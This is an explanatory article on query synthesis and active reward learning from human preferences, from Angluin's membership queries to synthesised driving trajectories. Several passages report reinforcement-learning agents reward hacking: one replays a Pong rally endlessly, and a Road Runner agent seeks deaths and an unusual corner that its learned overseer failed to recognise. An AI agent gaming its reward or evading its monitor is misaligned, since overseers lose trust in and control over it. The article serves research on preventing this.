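# Query synthesis for human feedback in reinforcement learning

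## Learning a reward from human answers, and why recorded behaviour leaves gaps

Query synthesis is a way of collecting human feedback in which a machine-learning system constructs the situations a person judges. Most systems instead pick them from a record of real events. The method dates to the 1980s and comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses its own training examples. More recently it has been used in reinforcement learning, where human answers define what an agent should aim for. The situations that matter most there are often ones nobody wants to create just to ask about them.

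Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in a game, a simulation or the physical world, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward at each step, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has no score, so a programmer would have to compute a reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula often rewards behaviour the programmer did not want. But people who could never write the formula can still recognise a clean table, and reward learning relies on this ability. People judge examples of behaviour, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent then trains on the reward model's output, which takes very little computation to produce. Each item shown to a person for judgement is called a query,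 and the person who answers is called the labeller.

### Scores and comparisons

In the most direct query, the labeller scores one piece of behaviour, and the reward model learns to reproduce the score. In the other common form, the labeller watches two short clips and chooses the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought reward learning from human feedback to modern neural networks. It used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. On simulated robots, comparisons also worked much better even when a program supplied exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to fit. On Atari video games, neither form was consistently better.

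A comparison says only which clip won, so the reward model needs a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic formula that statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired contests. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. Then

P(labeller prefers A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

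Suppose the model gives clip A a total reward of 2 and clip B a total reward of 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the predicted chance that the labeller picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, so the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B. If the labeller picks B, training moves the two totals closer together, and if such answers continue, B's total rises above A's.

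The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. It also doesn't determine how a total is divided among the steps of a clip, so many reward functions can fit the same answers. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a simulated off-road navigation robot in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained several reward models on the same comparisons and used each one, together with the ordinary task reward, to train a robot. Three annotators then compared the resulting paths without knowing which robot had produced them. When the learned reward had the larger of the two weights tested, the annotators chose the comparison-only version's paths 23% of the time. Adding a penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards raised this to 82% without any further human judgement.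 The panel was small, but the difference is far larger than the spread between annotators.

### The usual loop, and the noise in it

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acted and trained on the current reward model. In the second, a selection step cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recent behaviour and sent pairs of them to a labeller, who could choose one clip, call them equal or decline to compare. In the third, the reward model retrained on all the answers so far. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on most of the simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons given in under an hour.

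The loop has to continue throughout training because the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward and the agent exploited what it missed. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over. Such behaviour, which scores highly on the reward model but which the labeller would not approve of, is called reward hacking.

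Nine years later, comparing recorded clips is still common. Nayak and colleagues collected 350 queries in which people compared clips of a robot driving between the same start and goal, past the same obstacles. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses a vision-language model for the labelling, describes the standard approach as labelling the agent's own stored behaviour. It notes that somebody has to choose among the clips because N stored segments make N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. For 1,000 segments, that is 499,500 pairs.

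The answers contain mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show. This assumption lowers the prediction in the example above from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps it at 0.95, however large the gap in reward, which limits how much one careless click can distort the model. Researchers who use a simulated labeller, a program that answers from a known reward function, often corrupt its answers on purpose. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) altered 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another.

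People's scores also drift over time. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined recordings of 50 people who each watched agents learn three video games and scored them continuously between −1 and 1 during play. Stretches of play that looked nearly identical received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen suspect that people's standards change, so that early on they reward an agent for exploring at all, and later they expect it to head for the goal. Wandering attention would produce much the same pattern. To counter the drift in particular, they took windows of ten consecutive scores, about five seconds of play, and turned each window into 45 comparisons, treating any difference below 5% of the scale as a tie.

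With the 15 evaluators who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons beat agents trained on the raw scores in all three games. The advantage shrank without the short windows, which supports drift as the explanation. With all 50 evaluators, the method fell slightly behind raw scores in one game and recovered only when Ji and Chen had the 50 separate reward models vote on each pair. Comparisons therefore reduce the noise from careful evaluators, but careless evaluators still have to be outvoted. This matters for any plan to ask fewer, better questions, because each wrong answer has more influence when there are fewer answers.

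### Choosing what to ask

Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison yields at most one bit of information. A labeller's time is also the expensive part of the loop. An acquisition function scores how useful a label for each item would be, and the system asks the labeller about the highest-scoring item.

The most common way to choose queries is by ensemble disagreement. The system trains several reward models separately and measures how much their predictions differ on each candidate query. Christiano and colleagues trained three models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they planned to show people, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

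Information gain is a more careful measure. It takes the uncertainty about the labeller's answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward function were known:

gain = H(answer) − average over reward models of H(answer, given that model),

where H is entropy in bits. Take two reward models that fit the answers so far equally well. On one pair of clips the first model puts the chance that A wins at 0.9 and the second puts it at 0.1. The average is 0.5, a full bit of uncertainty, but each model alone would leave only 0.47 bits, so the question is worth 0.53 bits. On another pair both models say 0.5. That answer is just as unpredictable and it is worth nothing, because both models explain it equally well whichever way it falls.

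The designer wants information about the reward function in order to train a better agent. The value of information is the expected gain in the agent's later performance from one more answer. It can differ sharply from both measures above. A question that the ensemble disagrees about has no value if it concerns a situation the agent will never meet. If all the reward models wrongly rate some harmful behaviour as excellent, they show no disagreement, but an answer would be very useful. Christiano and colleagues named the value of information as the ideal and left it to later work. Computing it exactly would mean retraining the reward model for each possible answer, finding the best behaviour under each retrained model, and averaging its performance over everything that could happen in use. This is infeasible for realistic tasks, so every practical system maximises a proxy.

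Recent papers use different rules to choose queries, but they draw the candidates from stored behaviour. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers uniform sampling, disagreement, entropy and k-center, a rule that spreads the queries over the stored data. *UBP2* (2026) ranks pairs by adding the ensemble's average prediction to the spread of its predictions, and takes the top pairs from the agent's replay buffer, the store of its past experience. *LEMUR* (2026) found that choosing the most uncertain pairs from a tenfold candidate pool brought only a modest improvement over choosing pairs uniformly. That result comes from ordinary control tasks, in which a random clip is usually about as instructive as any other. The case for careful selection is strongest when a few clips matter far more than the rest, but selection can only find those clips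 if they are already stored.

### Recorded or constructed

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) sorts query methods by where the item comes from. In pool-based selection, the system ranks a store of recorded or sampled items and asks about the highest-ranked ones. A stream-based system sees items one at a time and immediately decides whether to ask about each or discard it. In query synthesis, the system generates the item and can ask about anything it can represent. Recorded items have the great advantage of making sense, while generated ones may not. An early experiment with handwritten characters produced images that people could not read.

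Constructing queries has an advantage when the event of interest is rare. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 1 of every 10,000 clips, independently from clip to clip, and training the reward model requires 20 labelled examples of it.

| Method | Labels needed | Clips to record | Times the event really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling clips at random | about 200,000 | about 200,000 | about 20 |
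| Pool-based selection | 20, if selection is perfect | about 200,000 | about 20 |
| Query synthesis | 20, if every attempt succeeds | none | none |

Random labelling takes too much human work. The contractors in Christiano et al. needed three to five seconds per query, and at that rate 200,000 answers would take between 170 and 280 hours. Pool-based selection removes nearly all of that work, and it may be enough when the event is harmless. But it doesn't change the last column, because the agent still has to run for 200,000 clips and the car still leaves the road twenty times.

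A smaller pool may not contain the event. The chance that 10,000 clips all miss it is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.37, and a 95% chance of including it at least once requires about 30,000 clips. Published systems work at roughly this scale. For example, 700 comparisons, each chosen from ten candidate pairs, draw on 7,000 pairs, or 14,000 clips if none repeats. Those clips would contain 1.4 examples of the event on average, and about one time in four they would contain none. Even when the pool does hold an example, the acquisition function has to rank it highly, and reward models trained on the same ordinary clips may all make the same mistake about an unusual one.

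The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also specific to the place where the behaviour was recorded. In use, the agent may start from other positions or meet other traffic, and an event that was rare in the log can become frequent. This difference between training and use, called distribution shift, makes the missing labels matter more than one would expect from the event's frequency in the log.

Query synthesis avoids the recording and the harm only if the generator can produce the event in a form that a person can judge. A generator trained on the same log may have no more information about the event than the log contains. One that encodes the rules of the environment, such as a physics simulator, is more likely to be able to produce it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) constructs comparisons between pairs of imagined trajectories, which are sequences of states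 and actions that no agent carried out. A pair counts as informative only if the reward functions still consistent with earlier answers differ on which trajectory is better.

### Two reward functions that agree on everything common

Rarity matters partly because a reward model that has learned the common cases cannot be trusted on the uncommon ones. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) show why with a version of the trolley problem in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, which introduced the query-synthesis method ReQueST. A train is running along a track, and the driver can divert it to another. One candidate reward function is consequentialist and favours harming as few people as possible. The other is deontological and forbids the driver from steering the train into people it would otherwise have missed.

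In the common states of the training environment, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other. With three people ahead and nobody on the other track, both reward functions favour diverting. With nobody ahead and three people on the other track, or one ahead and four on the other, both favour staying. The two reward functions would therefore fit a labeller's answers about such states equally well, however many questions the labeller answered correctly.

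The consequentialist and deontological reward functions disagree only when the current track has more people than the other track and the other track is not empty, such as when five people are ahead and one is on the side track. In these states, the consequentialist function favours diverting and the deontological one favours staying. If the system starts with equal confidence in the two, an answer about one of these states provides one bit of information, the most that a two-way question can yield. Questions about the common states, where the functions agree, provide no information about which function is right.

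Settles uses the term "region of uncertainty" for the part of the space where models that agree on all the labelled data still disagree with each other. In the train example, a good acquisition function would find that region at once if it could search there, but a pool-based system can search only the states in its pool. No recorded state separates the two reward functions, so even perfect labels and a perfect measure of information would not help. Reddy and colleagues instead build a state that does separate them and ask a person about it.

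The example assumes that the two right reward functions are already among the candidates, which may not be true in real cases. An ensemble of neural networks trained only on the common states might contain two consequentialist reward functions and no deontological one, and the networks would then agree in the five-against-one state. Being able to construct any state helps only as far as the acquisition function leads to the right one.

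### The price of waiting for real catastrophes

One could also collect labels on dangerous events by letting the agent approach them and having a person step in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* and measured how much human time it took. A person watched every frame, blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe and substituted a safe one. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

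Without oversight, an agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not stop. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where points came more easily, so training kept pushing it towards deaths that the Blocker failed to recognise. One early version of the Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent found that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, a position that looked unlike the rest of the game. As part of the remedy, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting label errors among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

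Saunders and colleagues express the human cost as a product of three numbers:

time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed).

In Pong, the human spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, saw the agent enter the forbidden zone about once every 166 frames, and needed 120 such examples, which took about four hours in total. The examples came quickly because an untrained agent often enters the zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and each example then took about 100,000 frames to appear. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or 110 days of continuous watching, to teach one simple rule. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which walking off a ledge is fatal, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and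 the researchers estimated that overseeing it would take a year or more.

So the safer the agent becomes, the more human time it takes to find out what it would do wrong. Faster labelling cannot help much, because the researchers assume a person needs at least a tenth of a second per observation. The middle number, observations per catastrophe, has no such limit. If half of the observations shown to the person were catastrophes, labelling for Pong would take 0.8 × 2 × 120 seconds, a little over three minutes. The researchers suggest two ways to raise the share of catastrophes. One is to train an agent in simulation to seek them out. The other is to have the agent learn a model of its world from safe experience and use it to work out which actions would be catastrophic without trying them.

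## Handwritten digits: constructed questions that people could not answer

The theory of constructed questions is older than reward learning. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defined the basic kind, the membership query. A learning program has to identify a set, and it presents an item to an oracle, a person or program that knows which items belong. The oracle answers yes if the item is in the set and no if it isn't. In Angluin's poker example, the items are pairs of hands, and the set contains every pair in which the first hand beats the second. For a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the answer is no. The program can choose any two hands and doesn't have to wait for them to come up in a game.

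This freedom lets a program change an item one part at a time. Suppose an alarm has 20 switches and sounds whenever all the switches in any one of five combinations are on. The program starts with a setting that sounds the alarm, turns off one switch, and asks whether the alarm would still sound. If not, it turns the switch back on. It repeats this for each of the other switches that are on. After at most 20 questions, only the switches of one combination are still on. Angluin proved that a method of this kind finds all five combinations with at most 100 membership queries, although the switches have more than a million settings.

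However, the method needs starting points, and the oracle has to supply them by giving counterexamples to the program's guesses. Without one, being able to ask about anything may help very little. If the alarm sounds at exactly one setting of the 20 switches, the program may have to ask about 1,048,575 settings before it knows which one.

### Ten labels instead of a thousand

The reduction in labels is easiest to see with a single threshold. Freund, Seung and colleagues call this problem the high-low game in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*. An unknown number w lies between 0 and 1. Points above w are positive, points below it are negative, and the program has to locate w from labelled points. At each stage it knows that w lies between the highest negative point and the lowest positive point labelled so far.

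Suppose w is 0.3. The program asks about 0.5, and the answer is positive, so w lies below 0.5. It then asks about 0.25 (negative), 0.375 (positive) and 0.3125 (positive). After these four answers, w must lie between 0.25 and 0.3125, an interval one-sixteenth as long as the original. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers reduce it to 1/1,024 of its original length. If future points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the program will misclassify fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. Labelling random points is much slower, because most of them land far from w and add no information. After m random labels, the interval has shrunk only in proportion to 1/m, so reaching an error rate of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels.

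The program can get the same saving by searching a pool of existing points, as Settles describes. It collects 1,000 unlabelled points, sorts them and asks about the one in the middle. If that point is positive, every point above it is positive too, and the search continues in the lower half. Ten labels are enough to determine the labels of all 1,000 points. Pool-based selection therefore does as well as query synthesis where unlabelled points are very easy to obtain.

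Query synthesis saves labels only where the pool lacks points that the search would query. If the threshold w lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and a log contains no points in that range, a search over the log can't locate w more precisely, while constructed queries can keep halving the range. If future points come from the same source as the log, very few will fall in the gap, so a misplaced threshold will cause very few errors. After a distribution shift, many may fall there.

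### Why choosing the questions is not always enough

Bisection needed only ten labels because future points fell evenly between 0 and 1. In *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples*, Eisenberg and Rivest (1990) asked what happens without that assumption. They used the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A program meets this standard if, whatever distribution the examples come from, it produces a rule with an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The error rate is the probability that the rule misclassifies a new example from the same distribution.

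Eisenberg and Rivest proved that membership queries cannot significantly reduce the total number of examples needed to learn thresholds, rectangles and many other kinds of rule. The program still needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random examples, where ε is the error rate and δ is the chance of failure. For an error rate of 0.001 and a 5% chance of failure, this expression is about 3,000.

Eisenberg (1992), in a master's thesis with the same title, gives the full proof, which uses an imagined adversary. Given a program that supposedly needs fewer examples, the adversary picks a second threshold so close to the true one that the program will almost certainly never query a point between them. The adversary then changes the source of examples so that one point between the thresholds turns up with probability ε. The two thresholds give that point different labels, so a program that chooses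 the wrong one has an error rate of at least ε and fails. In practice, only a random draw will reveal the point, and m draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. With ε at 0.001, this probability falls below 0.05 only after about 3,000 draws.

Bisection fails here because a very short interval can still contain a lot of probability. Freund and colleagues explain that random examples give information about both the correct labels and where future inputs will fall, while constructed examples tell us only about the labels. A pool of unlabelled examples provides the missing information about inputs.

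Assuming that no interval of length a holds more probability than s × a rules out such spikes and restores most of the saving. The program then only has to narrow w down to an interval of length ε/s, which takes about log₂(s/ε) questions, or 14 when s is 10 and ε is 0.001. Eisenberg and Rivest showed that a program using only random examples would still need at least (1/2ε) ln(1/δ) of them, or about 1,500.

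Even if every question has the highest possible information gain, a program may not learn what it needs to classify future inputs accurately. Freund and colleagues demonstrate this with a high-low game that has two thresholds, where each input tests one of them with equal probability. A program that constructs its own questions could ask only about the first threshold. Every answer would yield a full bit, but the program would learn nothing about the second threshold and would have to guess it. Half of all future inputs test the second threshold, so with a random guess the expected error rate would be at least one in six, however many questions the program asked.

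Eisenberg and Rivest's result matters less when a rare error does great harm, because PAC learning weighs mistakes only by how often they occur. Suppose a driving agent meets a particular dangerous situation once in every 10,000 situations, and an error there does as much harm as errors in a million ordinary situations. A reward model that is wrong only about the dangerous situation has an error rate of just 0.0001, but its errors do 100 times as much harm on average as those of a model that is wrong about every ordinary situation and right about the dangerous one. A designer who already knows that the situation is dangerous has reason to ask about it however rare it is, and doesn't need thousands of random examples to find out how often it occurs.

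The designer has to know roughly where to look. The adversary could hide a costly mistake in a tiny region as easily as a frequent one, and constructed questions would miss it in the same way.

### Finding hidden units by bisection

In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (1990), Baum and Lang applied bisection to neural networks with a single hidden layer of on-off units. Each hidden unit divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary (a line for two inputs, a plane for three). The unit is on for inputs on one side and off for the rest, and an output unit combines the results. Finding weights that fit a set of examples is NP-hard even for two hidden units, so no known method is both fast and certain to work. Backpropagation, the usual training method, starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, and it can get stuck.

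Queries allowed Baum and Lang to find the hidden units one at a time:

1. Take one positive and one negative example. Since the network treats them differently, the boundary of at least one hidden unit must cross the straight line between them.
2. Ask for the label of the midpoint. If it matches the positive example, a boundary crosses the half nearer the negative one, and otherwise the half nearer the positive one. Repeat until the crossing point is precise enough.
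3. Move a short distance away in various directions and search for the boundary again, until there are as many points on it as the network has inputs.
4. Solve for the weights of the hidden unit from these points, then start again with another pair of examples.

A simpler calculation then finds the weights of the output unit. Baum had proved that the method can learn any network with up to four hidden units in a reasonable time. For larger networks, Baum and Lang relied on experiments in which another network served as the oracle and provided the exact answer to every question.

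On random target networks with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, or 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, backpropagation got stuck after 150 hours of computing with only 90% of its training data correct. The query method learned either target to 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. With 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, it found at least 197 of the hidden units in each of five trials and reached 98% accuracy or better. Baum and Lang concluded that methods such as query learning were essential to the future of neural networks. That prediction was wrong, since backpropagation went on to train nearly all neural networks.

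Baum and Lang's experiment with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 200 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, tells us more about rare cases. The target network had 200 hidden units. The method found only the middle 46, which matter for strings with roughly 100 ones, but the learned network still classified 99.7% of random strings correctly. Random strings rarely contain far more ones than zeros, so the missing units hardly affected the score. On strings with 150 ones, the learned network would give the same output whether the count was odd or even, so it would do no better than chance. The program constructed its questions between pairs of ordinary examples, so it missed whatever those examples didn't lead to. Baum and Lang point out that such omissions do little harm as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data.

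Midpoints were also a problem for parity, because a point halfway between two strings of ones and zeros contains halves, and "odd or even" has no meaning for halves. Baum and Lang solved this by using a known network to define the answer for every point in between.

People would also struggle with the number of questions. Locating 200 points on a boundary, each to ten binary digits, takes about 2,000 questions for a single hidden unit. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, answering them would take roughly two hours.

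### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, Baum (1991) expected that a human expert could answer the queries for most problems of interest. Lang and Baum tried this with handwritten digits in 1992. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the algorithm's typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, that people's answers were very inconsistent, and that the attempt failed. Settles adds that many of the images contained no recognisable symbol.

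The method itself produced the blurs. A computer stores an image as a list of pixel brightnesses, so the midpoint between pictures of a 5 and a 7 is their pixel-by-pixel average, which shows both digits overlaid at half strength. In the parity experiment, a network could define the right answer for a point that had no natural one, but human judgement is the only standard for digits, and people have no settled opinion about how to label an overlaid 5 and 7.

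Bisection is also unusually sensitive to wrong answers, because its questions move towards the boundary, where people find it hardest to decide, and each answer permanently rules out half of the remaining interval. In the example with w at 0.3, a wrong first answer would confine the search to points above 0.5, however many later answers were correct. If each answer is correct 90% of the time, ten answers are all correct only 35% of the time. With 1,000 random labels, most mistakes would be on points far from the boundary, where correct labels on neighbouring points would reveal them.

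Answers to questions close to the boundary may be little better than random guesses, which carry almost no information. The program's expected gain of one bit per question was calculated for a labeller who always knew the answer.

Angluin foresaw part of this difficulty in 1988. If the experts were doctors and the items were X-rays of possible tumours, a program might struggle to generate realistic X-rays with the features it wanted to ask about. Angluin suggested that questions about general descriptions might work better than questions about individual images. Later systems use a generative model to keep constructed items realistic. This helps with unreadable images but less with ambiguous ones, since a carefully drawn character halfway between a 5 and a 7 is still hard to classify. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people were typically inconsistent about where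 one concept ends and another begins.

### Allowing "I don't know" and wrong answers

One response was to drop the theory's assumption of a perfect oracle. Angluin and colleagues introduced the limited membership query, which the oracle may answer with "I don't know", and the malicious membership query, which it may answer wrongly. In both cases an adversary chooses the affected items, but their number is limited. The program's final rule may classify the "I don't know" items either way, so if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, either label is acceptable.

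Repeating a question works well when mistakes are independent. If a labeller is wrong 10% of the time, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8%. Angluin and colleagues studied the harder case in which the same item always gets the same answer, so repetition is useless and the program has to check an answer against answers about related items. They found efficient methods for rules like the alarm's, with both "I don't know" answers and wrong ones. But they constructed another class of rules for which the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of affected items.

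Their methods for handling wrong answers still require one oracle that never errs. Whenever the program proposes a complete rule, this oracle must confirm it or give a genuine counterexample. Few people could do this for a rule that covers every possible image. Angluin's earlier paper suggested testing the proposed rule on randomly drawn, labelled examples instead, but this again requires recorded data.

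Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995), in *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, modelled an oracle that may answer incorrectly near the boundary, where Lang and Baum had encountered errors. They extended Baum's algorithm so that it could still learn a region enclosed by two flat boundaries despite these errors. Baum's version required both boundaries to pass through the origin, but theirs works for any two flat boundaries.

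Blum and colleagues justify the model by noting that typical examples do not come from near the boundary. This assumption is reasonable for digits, because people who write a 5 are trying to make it look like a 5. It is less safe for a reward model, because reward hacking can lead the agent into situations that people find hard to judge. People can honestly answer "I don't know" in such cases, but the designer still has to decide what the agent should do.

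### Turning to recorded examples

The other response was to choose among real inputs instead of constructing them. Freund and colleagues analysed a method called query by committee. The program draws an unlabelled input at random and picks two rules, also at random, from all those that fit the labels so far. It requests a label only if the two rules give the input different labels, and otherwise discards the input and draws another. Ensemble disagreement, which Christiano and colleagues used to choose video clips, applies the same idea to neural networks.

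Query by committee also solves the two-threshold problem. Its questions yield 0.84 bits on average, less than the full bit from bisection, but they cover both thresholds because the inputs do. Freund and colleagues proved that the error rate falls exponentially with the number of questions, provided the expected information per question stays above some fixed minimum. Constructed questions had achieved this exponential decrease for a single threshold with evenly spread inputs, and the committee extends it to a wide range of smooth rules without knowing the distribution in advance.

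Settles gives an example in which a program learned to tell real messages about baseball from those about hockey. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy when it chose the messages it was most uncertain about, and 73% when it chose at random. The uncertain messages may be hard to classify, but they usually have a right answer because each writer had a topic in mind, just as someone who writes a 5 badly still meant to write a 5.

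A labeller can still make mistakes on recorded examples, but Freund and colleagues assumed answers without errors and named noisy answers as an important open problem. The method also needs more unlabelled inputs per question as it improves, because in their analysis the chance that the two rules disagree equals the expected error rate. At an error rate of 0.001, only about 1 input in 1,000 leads to a question. Discarding the other 999 takes almost no effort if they are messages or scanned digits, but if each input is a stretch of driving, the agent has to drive all of them.

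Query synthesis kept a clear advantage where the answers did not come from people. Settles reports on a "robot scientist", described by King and colleagues in 2004 and 2009, that designed its own experiments to investigate yeast metabolism. Each experiment combined a yeast mutant with a mixture of chemicals for it to grow in. A laboratory robot carried out the experiment, and the label was whether the yeast grew. The materials cost a third as much as they would have if the robot had always run the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as for random experiments. Even a query with a mixture nobody had made before had a definite answer, because the yeast either grew or didn't. A reward model has to predict what people approve of, which no laboratory instrument can measure.

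## Simulated driving: building pairs of trajectories to compare

Lang and Baum's unreadable blurs came from averaging pixels. A system that builds driving queries can avoid this problem by constructing only the steering and acceleration commands and leaving the rest to a simulator. Any sequence of commands then produces a drive that obeys the simulator's physics and that a person can watch. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) built queries for reward learning this way in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their system shows a labeller two trajectories of a car in traffic, and the labeller picks the better one. The system then computes a new pair that should narrow down the labeller's reward function as far as possible.

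### From features to predicted answers

A designer first chooses the features, a few numbers that summarise a whole trajectory. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restated the method and extended it. For driving they used four features: the distance to the closest lane, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to other vehicles. The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features φ(ξ):

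R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + w₃φ₃(ξ) + w₄φ₄(ξ).

The features are fixed, so learning the reward function means finding the four weights in w. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change which trajectories are better, so the method considers only weight vectors of length 1 or less.

For two trajectories A and B, let ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference in their features. The chance that the labeller picks A is

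P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ)),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with weighted sums as the two totals. Suppose there are only two features, speed and distance from the other car, and A is 3 units faster than B but passes 3 units closer, so ψ = (3, −3). A labeller in a hurry might have the weights (0.9, 0.2). These favour A by 2.1 and give a 0.89 chance of choosing it. For a cautious labeller with the weights (0.2, 0.9), B is better by 2.1 and the chance of choosing A is 0.11.

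The system keeps a probability distribution over weight vectors and updates it with Bayes' rule after each answer:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w).

If the hurried and the cautious weights start equally likely and the labeller picks A, their probabilities become 0.89 and 0.11. In practice there are infinitely many weight vectors and no simple formula for the distribution, so Bıyık and Sadigh represented it with 1,000 sampled vectors. They drew these with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability.

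### Removing half of the possibilities

Besides the two control sequences, the system chooses a starting state and the controls of the other cars, which both trajectories share. It therefore builds a traffic situation together with two ways of driving through it. With x₀ for the starting state, u_R for the other cars' controls, and u_A and u_B for the two control sequences, the system solves

maximise over x₀, u_R, u_A, u_B: min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] },

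where E is the average over the current distribution of w.

The two terms come from the update rule. After an answer of A, the system multiplies the probability of each weight vector w by P(A | w). Since P(A | w) is less than 1, the probabilities add up to less than 1 before the system rescales them, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. The system doesn't know which answer it will get, so it maximises the smaller of the two possible volumes removed. This method is usually called volume removal.

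Suppose there are four equally likely weight vectors. On one pair of trajectories, three of them give A a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.1. The answer A would remove 0.3 of the volume and the answer B would remove 0.7, so the pair scores 0.3. On another pair, two vectors give A a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1. Either answer would remove 0.5, so the system would choose this pair over the first. This is the same principle as in the high-low game, applied to a space with one dimension per feature.

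A quasi-Newton optimiser searches for the best pair, starting from some set of controls and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the score. Every drive it produces is physically possible because the simulator computes the trajectories from the controls, but the traffic can be odd if the optimiser also controls the other cars. Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the other cars' controls in their experiments to get more realistic trajectories, which limited the situations the optimiser could create.

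Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on how many questions this takes. Always asking the best next question, without planning further ahead, removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive plan if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so if the best plan used 20 questions, choosing about 60 questions this way would remove at least 95% as much volume. The proof relies on a question removing less volume the more questions have come before it.

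The conditions are strict because they require the labeller's mistakes to follow the logistic formula, the sampled weight vectors to represent the distribution exactly, and the optimiser to find the best pair every time. The last condition often fails, because the score has many local peaks and a quasi-Newton optimiser can stop at any of them.

### Faster learning in simulation, and the first human answers

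In simulated driving, the method of Sadigh and colleagues converged to the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively and methods that did not synthesise them. The researchers could measure convergence because they used a simulated labeller with known weights. Their score was the cosine of the angle between the true weight vector and the average of the learned distribution, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For comparison, the hurried and cautious labellers above have quite different priorities, and the cosine between their weights is 0.42.

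This measure scores the weights rather than the driving they produce. Two different weight vectors can lead to the same best route, and a question that tells them apart would raise the cosine without improving the car's behaviour. In *APReL*, a paper on a software library that collects these methods, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh describe later alternatives that avoid such questions. One, by Wilde, Kulić and Smith in 2020, bases its questions on pairs of weight vectors for which acting on the wrong one would lose the most reward. These alternatives need fewer answers when the goal is to find the best trajectory, and they come closer to the value of information.

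Sadigh and colleagues followed their simulations with a user study. Bıyık and Sadigh later ran their own with ten people, who each answered 150 queries. The participants' driving preferences were very similar, in line with the earlier results. This is reassuring because people mostly agree about ordinary driving, but it does not show that the learned weights produce driving the participants would choose. After 70 queries, a simulated car with a fixed speed and steering based on the learned reward drove safely and sensibly.

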